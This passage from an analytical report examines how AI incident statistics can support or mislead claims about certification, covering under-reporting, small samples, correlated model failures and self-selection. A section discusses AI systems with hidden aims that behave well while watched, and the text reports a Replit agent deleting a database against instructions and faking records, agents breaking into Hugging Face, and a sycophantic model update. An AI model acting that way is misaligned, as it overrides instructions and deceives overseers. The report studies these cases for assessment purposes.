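The OECD's total is larger partly because it includes duplicates. Its software groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit that makes the news months after an accident can count as a second incident. The total also includes general articles about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's entries for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

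They also estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place that year. The estimate is rough, because it applies OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. It also counts inadequate replies, whereas the database mostly records deaths, injuries and lawsuits. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would contain fewer than one in 10,000 of these failures.

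News outlets cover some companies and some kinds of harm more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that news-based incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that slow-building harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, are probably under-counted because they rarely produce a single event to report. All of its cases came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from a child's own account.

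Undetected and unreported failures could bias a comparison of certified and uncertified systems in either direction. If well-known companies are more likely to seek certification, journalists will write about a larger share of the certified group's failures. If the certifier compares its clients' confidential reports with news stories about everyone else, the share of failures detected could differ between the groups by a factor of a hundred, and the formula would be of little use without an estimate of both shares.

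*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that operators have much better information about their own systems than outsiders do. Outsiders cannot analyse that information unless operators share it.

### What the law requires companies to report

As of December 2026, the main laws that require reports specifically about AI incidents are these:

| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Main gaps |
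|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Not yet in force, because the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Does not apply to companies that only deploy the models |
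| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model | Ordinary harms; no duty to publish the reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Similar to California | Takes effect only in 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting by developers of the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Some sectors have their own rules, such as crash reporting for driverless cars.

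Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" excludes many harms that most people would call serious, and note that nobody has a mandate to combine the European reports or share them with the public. California's reporting threshold is also high. In a widely reported attack in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider this a reportable incident under SB 53. Some failures of AI agents in 2026 came to light only because outsiders investigated them.

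*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Even a stricter version of the law would do little to improve the invented comparison if it still applied only to the developers of the most advanced models. None of the laws in the table would normally require a shop to report that its customer service agent had made a false promise about a refund. Privacy law may require the shop to report a leak of customers' data, but the report might not mention that an AI agent caused the leak.

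### Estimating what is missing

An assessor can estimate the detection share by planting failures and counting how many appear in the statistics. Companies already do this when they send their staff fake phishing emails. With an operator's consent, an assessor could add 20 transcripts containing known mistakes to the conversations that staff review. If 12 of them appear in the incident log, the estimated detection share for that part of the process is about 60%. With only 20 planted failures, the true share could plausibly be between 36% and 81%.

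This works only if the planted failures are as hard to notice as real ones and staff do not know which are planted. The first condition is hard to meet because people tend to plant the kinds of mistakes they already know about, so the result is probably too high. The test also covers only the steps after the point where the assessor plants the failure. Planting mistakes in transcripts tests whether reviewers notice and report them, but not whether a real customer would have realised the agent was wrong.

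*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests using test data with known error rates, or logging near misses, meaning failures that someone catches before they do harm. It describes operators' own audit data as the most direct source of these numbers, but getting that data again requires the operators' cooperation.

The other method compares two independent lists of incidents. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many people have a disease when no register is complete, and biologists use it to count animals. Suppose an operator's log contains 40 incidents and a consumer organisation has a list of 30 involving the same agents in the same year, with 12 incidents on both lists. The log therefore contains 12 of the consumer organisation's 30, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, its 40 entries imply a total of about 100:

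estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are on neither.

The key assumption is that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. If customers who complain to the consumer organisation usually complain to the operator as well, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. With 24 incidents in common instead of 12, the formula would give a total of only 50. The AIID and the OECD's monitor are a poor pair because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, they probably draw on many of the same sources. Comparing them would miss the failures that never made the news.

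Too little overlap causes the opposite error. If the operator mostly logs data leaks and the consumer organisation mostly hears about refunds, few incidents will appear on both lists and the estimated total will be too high. The hospital study by Classen and colleagues is an extreme case, because the counts from its three methods add up to exactly 393, the reported total. Either no two methods found the same injury, in which case the formula would divide by zero, or the total counts some injuries twice.

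A random sample of conversations makes a good second list, because its selection does not depend on what the staff noticed. But serious incidents may be too rare to find this way. If the certified agents in the invented example had 20 real incidents in 250 million conversations, reviewers would have to read 12.5 million transcripts to expect to find one. Sampling is more practical for common mistakes, such as wrong answers about opening hours.

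Any method an assessor chooses has to cover both the certified and uncertified groups, because the formula uses the ratio of their detection shares. A certifier can require its clients to take part, but it would have to persuade uncertified operators.

Without such data, an assessor can still work out a range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends this kind of bound, which widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. If each group's detection share in the invented example is known only to lie between 30% and 60%, the true rate ratio could be anything from 0.33 to 1.33. The certifier could show that certified agents had the lower rate without knowing either share exactly, by showing that the detection share of certified operators is more than two thirds of that of uncertified ones.

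## Small numbers, shared models and disasters that have not happened yet

If the certifier in the invented example has dealt with the detection problem, so that both groups notice and report the same share of their incidents, the rate ratio per conversation is 0.67. The certified agents therefore had a third fewer incidents per conversation, but they had only five incidents in total.

### How much five incidents can show

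At the uncertified agents' rate, the certified agents' 250 million conversations would have produced 7.5 incidents on average. If certification made no difference and incidents occurred independently, chance alone would produce a yearly count at or below the certifier's 5 about 24% of the time.

A 95% confidence range shows the same uncertainty by giving the true rate ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The method for calculating it produces a range that includes the true value in 95% of studies. In the invented example, the range runs from about 0.2 to 1.6, so certified agents might have anywhere from 80% fewer incidents than uncertified ones to 60% more. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the certified group having only five incidents, so adding another 50,000 uncertified agents would barely narrow the range.

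The certifier's original figure, "67% fewer incidents" per agent, would pass a significance test. At a rate of 3%, the 500 certified agents would be expected to have 15 incidents, and they would have 5 or fewer by chance less than one time in 300. But a significance test only addresses whether chance could explain the gap, and much of this gap exists because the certified agents held half as many conversations each.

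HITRUST's breach rate of 0.38% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1% if it came from 4 breaches among 1,050 environments, and 0.27% to 0.52% if it came from 38 among 10,000. With the smaller sample, the drop from the previous year's 0.59% would amount to about two fewer breaches, which could easily be due to chance.

### When nothing has gone wrong

Some certifiers will have no incidents to report. A simple rule gives the highest incident rate consistent with that record.

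Suppose each deployment has the same probability *p* of an incident in a year. The chance that one deployment gets through the year without an incident is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent deployments all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. It has only a 5% chance when

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

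*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies also use it when a suspected side effect did not appear in their trials.

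After 500 deployment-years without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% a year, or three incidents a year among 500 agents. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 deployment-years without an incident, or 60 years for 500 agents.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events. The first is how thoroughly anyone looked for them, and the second is how many patients were followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the second. If operators detect only half of their incidents, the upper limit on the annual incident rate after 500 deployment-years with no reported incidents doubles to 1.2%.

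The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual rate, which may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such limits as cautious estimates in further calculations may give bad results. An insurer that priced policies at 0.6% when the true rate was 0.01% would charge sixty times too much for the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that comparing two options by this rule can give incoherent results. For example, if 500 certified and 5,000 uncertified deployments had no incidents in a year, their upper limits would be 0.6% and 0.06%, and the certified group would look ten times worse only because it is smaller.

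A better way to compare a group that had no incidents with another group is to calculate how many it would be expected to have at the other group's rate. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that zero events in one group can be clear evidence of a benefit if the other group had a moderate number. If similar uncertified deployments have an incident rate of 3% a year, we would expect 15 incidents in 500 certified deployment-years, and seeing none would be extremely unlikely without some real difference between the groups. If the uncertified rate is 0.1%, we would expect only half an incident, and there would be a 61% chance of seeing none even without a real difference.

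Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a system's reliability, and then sees it run for a time *t* without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another *t* without failure. By this reasoning, 500 clean deployment-years would justify about a 50% chance of completing the next 500 without a failure. An observer with good prior reasons for confidence can expect better odds, but those reasons must come from outside the record.

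### How many deployments a proper test needs

Researchers who plan a study usually want a good chance of detecting a difference if it exists. This chance is called the study's power, and 80% is a common target. For two equal groups with yearly incident rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of deployments needed in each is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a halving from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 deployments in each group for a year, while detecting a halving from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000. Either study would record about 47 incidents in the uncertified group and 23 in the certified group. The number of incidents largely determines how much a comparison can show, and safer systems produce fewer of them.

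A certifier with 500 clients has little chance of detecting such an effect in one year. If certification halved an annual incident rate of 1%, its clients would have 2.5 incidents on average instead of 5. Even if the certifier knew the original rate exactly, only a year with no incidents would be unusual enough to count as evidence by the same standard, and that would happen about 8% of the time.

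The certifier can collect data for more years, pool its data with that of other certifiers, or count milder incidents, which are more frequent. Counting milder incidents is the easiest option, but if certified agents give fewer wrong answers about opening hours, that does not show that they leak less personal data.

### Why 500 deployments may be worth only 84

All these calculations assume that an incident in one deployment does not make an incident in another more likely. AI deployments often break this assumption because many run on the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for the certifier and insurer AIUC, reports that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. In 2025, one of them, OpenAI, updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after users found that it flattered people and reinforced their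 delusions. Every product that used the updated model could have had this fault at the same time.

Researchers in other fields have a standard correction for this. Cows on one farm share feed and infections, so testing 100 of them reveals less about a country's cattle than testing one cow on each of 100 farms. As *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains, grouping of this kind reduces the effective sample size and with it the power to detect a difference. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for the design effect, the factor by which the grouping shrinks the sample:

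design effect = 1 + ρ × (*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of members in each group, and the correlation ρ measures how alike members of the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different groups) to 1 (identical). If 500 deployments run on 5 models, with 100 on each, a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95. The 500 deployments then provide about as much information as 84 independent ones (500 ÷ 5.95).

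The correlation for AI incidents seems to be unknown. In education and similar fields, most values lie between 0 and 0.20. The last column of this table applies the formula behind the rule of three to the effective number of deployments, which is only a rough approximation:

| Correlation | Design effect | Effective number of deployments | Highest plausible yearly rate after a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
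| 0 | 1 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 84 | 3.5% |
| 0.20 | 20.8 | 24 | 12% |
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 45% |

In the last row, all deployments on a model fail or survive together, so the certifier has only five independent observations. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* similarly points out that if all patients in a medical practice were identical, measuring more than one of them would have no advantage.

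Signing up more clients has limited value if they use the same few models. With five models and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of deployments can never exceed 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100, even with a million actual deployments. The certifier would learn more from clients that use other models.

Even different models may not fail independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that separately developed models can share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Having five of them vote on the answer brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have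 allowed.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in market simulations with AI agents, failures were more correlated between two strong models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. It is an open question whether this also happens outside financial markets. If it does, a certifier whose clients use five leading models may have fewer than five independent groups.

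Deployments can also share a platform or a supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customer data. Such overlap may be especially common among certified agents, since some operators meet most of a standard's requirements through the same supplier.

However, shared models weaken a comparison of certified and uncertified agents less than they weaken an estimate of either group's incident rate. If both groups use the same models in similar proportions, a bad update raises both rates, and much of its effect cancels out of their ratio. An assessor can therefore compare certified and uncertified agents that run on the same model and then combine the results across models. The cancellation helps an insurer less, because it has to pay all the claims in a bad year, whichever group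 had more of them.

A certifier could also help readers by publishing each incident's date, model and platform. If all five incidents in the invented example happened in the week after one model update, they would be closer to one event than to five.

### What an update does to the record

A car that has driven safely for ten years is still the same car, apart from wear, but an AI agent with the same name and certificate may run on a different model than it did three months ago, with new instructions and access to new tools.

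Littlewood and Strigini write that a programmer who repairs one fault in ordinary software may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. To be as confident as before the repair, users have to run the new version for a long time without seeing it fail. Past records predict future failures only if the system and the conditions of use stay similar.

Suppose 500 agents go a whole year without an incident, but their provider replaces the model at the start of each quarter. The newest model then has only 125 deployment-years of use. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the incident rate of 0.6% a year if the earlier quarters count in full, and 2.4% if they are excluded. The right figure usually lies between the two, because parts of the system, such as the cap on what the agent may spend, may have stayed the same.

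How much the old record should count depends on what else is known about the change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points to methods that carry over evidence of safe operation from before a change, assuming the change was an improvement. An operator can support this assumption by running the old and new versions on the same test cases, though a version that does better on those tests could still do worse on something nobody tested.

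Changing the standard raises a similar problem. If a certifier revises its requirements every quarter, a year's figures for "certified agents" combine agents that met four different versions. A low incident rate among agents certified in January is only indirect evidence about the requirements a new applicant must meet in December. Publishing the rate by version would solve this, but it would split an already small number of incidents among four versions.

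An agent's safety record can go out of date even if the agent stays the same, because attackers can get better tools. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. An agent that had gone the previous two years without a successful attack had never faced attackers with tools like that.

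AI as a whole also improves quickly, so a certifier that compares different periods can mistake that improvement for an effect of certification. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that from 2023 to 2025 recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 56% a year. The underlying data are noisy and combine many kinds of harm, but if the trend is roughly right, comparing this year's certified agents with last year's uncertified ones would show about 56% fewer incidents per unit of use even if certification had no effect.

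### Disasters too rare to count

The same paper finds that the worst losses are growing while incidents per use become rarer. In 2022, the typical case was Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025, families were suing AI companies over deaths, and a solar company was suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature that had allegedly cost the plaintiff tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

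Statisticians call a distribution of losses heavy-tailed when a few very large losses make up most of the total. Suppose a group of agents causes 100 small incidents a year that cost $1,000 each, and has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 million. The small incidents cost $100,000 a year, and the disaster costs $1 million a year on average. Yet ten years of records have a 90% chance of containing no disaster. If certification halves the number of small incidents but leaves the chance of a disaster unchanged, recorded losses in a decade without a disaster will fall by 50%, while expected losses will fall by less than 5%.

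Certification might also greatly reduce the risk of a disaster without preventing small incidents, and the records would then show no benefit. Small and large incidents often have different causes. A badly written help page may lead an agent to give customers wrong answers every day, while a disaster might require an attacker, excessive permissions and a failed backup all at once.

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

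In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated for NASA how long it would take to verify a similar requirement by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Testing driverless cars poses the same problem, but the testing is measured in miles driven instead of hours.

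Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They applied this to six experimental programs and found that just finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority result. Three versions that each fail once in a million runs would together fail about three times in a trillion, but only if their failures are independent.

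Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so even programs from teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones. Tests of fairly unreliable programs can disprove independence, but no feasible test can prove it for extremely reliable ones. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

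A good record for the certifier's method does not solve this problem either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded every time so far. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the method's success rate and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts should put the chance of another at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). By the same reasoning, if a certifier had approved 20 systems and all of them proved extremely safe, the chance that the next one is not would still be 1 in 22. In practice the certifier would not even know that the first 20 were successes, since confirming each one could take longer than the system's life.

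A small chance that a certificate is wrong can account for most of the risk. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident in at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. A passenger on a randomly chosen new model would then face a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from models that were certified by mistake. Strigini adds that safe operation without surprises under strict monitoring rightly reassures people, because monitoring would soon expose a model that crashes every 100 flights.

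Not every use of AI needs such extreme reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. AI companies can also collect data faster than aircraft engineers could, because their products can hold millions of conversations a day. If agents hold 300 million conversations without a particular kind of failure, the rule of three puts the rate below 1 in 100 million conversations. This is strong evidence about failures that could happen in any ordinary conversation, even after a generous allowance for shared models. It is much weaker evidence about failures that need unusual conditions, because those conditions may not have arisen in any of the 300 million conversations.

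### Aims that a good record would not reveal

Some researchers worry that an advanced AI system might have different goals from its operators. If the system is capable enough to understand its situation, it may have a reason to behave well while people are watching it and could correct it. It would act on its own goals only when conditions changed, for example when it gained access to more money or staff stopped checking its work.

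A clean record is weak evidence against the possibility that an agent has bad aims it would hide under present conditions. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent has a serious ordinary fault, with a 10% chance of causing an incident each month. After two years without an incident, the chance that the agent has such a fault drops from 1% to about 0.08%, because a faulty agent would probably have failed by then. Now suppose the 1% refers to hidden bad aims instead. Two years without an incident are just as likely with bad aims as with good ones, so the probability stays at 1%.

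The argument does not establish that any such system exists, or that 1% is a sensible starting point. It also assumes that the system can reliably recognise when acting on its aims would be safe, and less capable systems will make mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. Whatever its cause, this behaviour appeared in ordinary use, so incident records can reveal some systems that act against instructions and hide it. But the records are least useful for the most capable systems.

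Evidence about hidden aims would have to come from other sources, such as tests that imitate the changed conditions or research on what happens inside the model. A certifier that runs such tests should report their results separately, because a low incident rate cannot replace them.

### When near misses help

Defenders of incident statistics can reply that disasters rarely come without warning. For every $1 million payment to a fraudster, there may be many that an employee stopped in time. These near misses are more frequent than disasters, so they provide more data.

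Near misses are most useful when a disaster would follow the same path and only one known safeguard prevents it. The rate of disasters is then the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that the safeguard fails. Suppose a group of agents attempts 200 large fraudulent payments a year and human approvers catch all but 1 in 1,000. A fraudulent payment will then go through about once every five years. An assessor can estimate the approvers' error rate by planting fake requests, but by the rule of three, the approvers would need to catch about 3,000 in a row to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

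This calculation is wrong if the safeguard tends to fail on exactly the cases that matter. The approver receives both crude and clever frauds, and one that catches most of the crude ones may still miss the clever ones. The problem is greater when another AI model does the checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that a model is likely to overlook the kinds of weakness it tends to create, and cites evidence that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

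The log also has to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a driverless car, which decides whether to let the car proceed or to intervene. In their example, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. Two are unnecessary interventions and two are missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", a reader can't tell how many were dangerous. They find that assessors who rely on such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

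It can be hard to tell whether an event was a near miss. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, either the braking prevented one or there was no danger. Analysts have to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation. A similar uncertainty arises when an employee blocks an AI agent's payment, unless someone later finds out whether the payment was legitimate.

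Counts of interventions are even less reliable when people use them as a score. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against extrapolating trends and against judging driverless cars by disengagements, the occasions when the automated system hands over control or a human driver takes it. Disengagements may fall because the software has improved, but they could also fall because the roads are easier or drivers have become too trusting. A certifier's report of fewer near misses among its clients is ambiguous in the same way, and near misses are easier to leave out of a log than actual harm.

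Combining several kinds of evidence is more promising than relying on any one of them. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposed method for AI components in vehicles, estimates failure probabilities separately for each driving situation and updates them as evidence comes in. Thousands of uneventful hours on a motorway therefore do not make up for a lack of data on icy junctions, as they could in a single average. An assessor could likewise estimate an AI agent's failure probabilities separately for answering questions, changing accounts and moving money.

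Nuclear insurance offers some evidence that experts can estimate rare risks before disasters accumulate. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers in the 1970s put the frequency of serious reactor incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. The paper attributes this partly to the insurers' engineers, who inspected the plants in detail. Reactors change slowly, though, so an inspector's knowledge stays useful for years, whereas an AI agent may run on a new model within months.

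## How self-selection alone can produce the gap

Suppose the certifier in the invented example has solved its counting problems. All agents are equally busy, operators in both groups detect the same share of their incidents, and there are enough years of data to rule out chance. The yearly incident rate is still 1% for certified agents and 3% for uncertified ones. Certification may have had no effect on these rates, because operators chose whether to apply. With this self-selection, the two groups may have differed before any audit.

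Imagine that there are only two kinds of operator. Careful ones have incidents in 0.385% of their agents each year and ordinary ones in 3.46%, and certification changes neither figure. Careful operators run 80% of the certified agents but only 15% of the uncertified ones:

| | Careful operators' agents | Their incidents | Ordinary operators' agents | Their incidents | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
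| Certified | 400 | 1.5 | 100 | 3.5 | 5 ÷ 500 = 1% |
| Uncertified | 750 | 2.9 | 4,250 | 147 | 150 ÷ 5,000 = 3% |

These rates match the certifier's figures and would justify the same slogan of "67% fewer incidents". Yet an ordinary operator that obtained the certificate would still have incidents at a rate of 3.46%. With a less extreme mix, self-selection would explain part of the gap and certification could explain the rest, but we can't tell from the overall rates how much each contributes.

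### Who has a reason to apply

Careful operators can get certified cheaply, because they already test their agents and keep good logs. Suppose a certificate would bring any operator $50,000 in extra profit. If meeting the standard costs a careful operator $20,000 and a careless one $200,000, only the careful one will apply.

Risky operators may have more to gain from certification, however. A well-known bank has little need for a certificate, but an unknown company may need one to win over doubtful customers, and some companies seek certification after an attack. If almost anyone can pass, the cost is similar for everyone, and the operators that most need to reassure customers apply first. Economists call this adverse selection. The certified group can then have a worse record than the rest even if certification improves safety.

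The direction therefore depends partly on how much harder it is for bad operators to meet the standard than for good ones. Studies of older schemes have found both directions.

### When worse performers joined

TRUSTe was an American company that sold privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that had Edelman on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each site's forms to see how much junk mail followed. It also installed any programs the site offered and scanned them for spyware.

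Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Complicated sites have more ways to fail, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms and found a smaller gap.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter entry requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. Only 3 of 287 BBBOnLine sites (1%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests. This fits the idea that a strict standard keeps out bad applicants, although with so few failures the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Strictness also hurt the programme commercially, as BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates, and later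 closed to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding that its certified sites were less trustworthy. It replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before certification. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe did not forbid adware or limit how many emails a site could send. A site could rewrite its privacy policy to earn the seal and still send hundreds of messages a week. The seal may have improved what TRUSTe examined while the sites that wanted it remained worse than average in other ways.

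Edelman also found that TRUSTe's membership became less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less trustworthy sites could exploit because users were slow to notice the change. The trend is less certain than the main result, because Edelman had no test data from earlier years and assumed that sites had not changed their behaviour.

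TRUSTe did not always re-examine its members either. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2015), approved a final order over its allegation that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). The company said it had missed less than 10% of the reviews due (PNRC, *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe*, 2014). A count of incidents at "certified" sites in those years would have included companies that TRUSTe had not re-examined on schedule.

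Worse performers also joined Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and public opinion had turned against the whole industry. The association required every member to adopt codes on pollution and safety, but at first it did not require outside checks on whether members followed them.

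King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the level expected for a plant of its size and sector. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. King and Lenox suggest that these firms had more to learn from it and needed more protection from regulators and campaigners.

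Members also reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, this result was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few firms that had joined or left during the study.

Accidents followed a similar pattern at first sight. The slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give rates for 1988 to 2001, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, and other plants had 1.12. On these figures alone, Responsible Care appears not to reduce accidents and might even increase them.

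The published study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), reached the opposite conclusion. To correct for self-selection, it used pollution rules that gave some firms a reason to join but should not have affected accidents directly. It estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year.

The result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. It also implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, almost four times the rate recorded at other plants. Members' plants may have been that much more dangerous, but the conclusion depends heavily on the correction being right.

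The same researchers found no such benefit for pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* that member firms' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme.

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get third-party certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically significant effect on emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare enough that the first study could have missed a modest benefit, but neither study provides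 evidence that adding an outside auditor made a large difference.

### When safer workplaces joined

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety, and ISO 45001 has since replaced it. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it set requirements for an organisation's procedures and did not specify how many accidents were acceptable.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, separated self-selection from the effect of certification in the United States. According to *The Future in Focus*, a podcast from the certification company LRQA, ten certifiers gave the researchers the names, addresses and certification dates of the workplaces they had certified, just over 1,300 in all. The researchers combined these records with a government survey of injuries.

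Workplaces that went on to adopt the standard already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), another certifier's account of the research, reports that each additional injury or illness case was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting a certified system in the next two years. Viswanathan and colleagues compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones over time and estimated that certification itself reduced cases by 20%.

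A simple comparison of the two groups would have combined these differences. For example, if adopters had started with 20% fewer cases and certification had then removed 20% of the rest, certified workplaces would have ended up with 36% fewer cases. A certifier that advertised the full 36% as the effect of certification would have exaggerated that effect by almost a factor of two.

In Denmark, only the first difference appeared. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 similar ones that did not. The adopters had 14% fewer severe accidents two years before certification and 15% fewer three years after it. A certifier with data only from the later period could have advertised "15% fewer severe accidents", although there was almost no change to attribute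 to the certificate.

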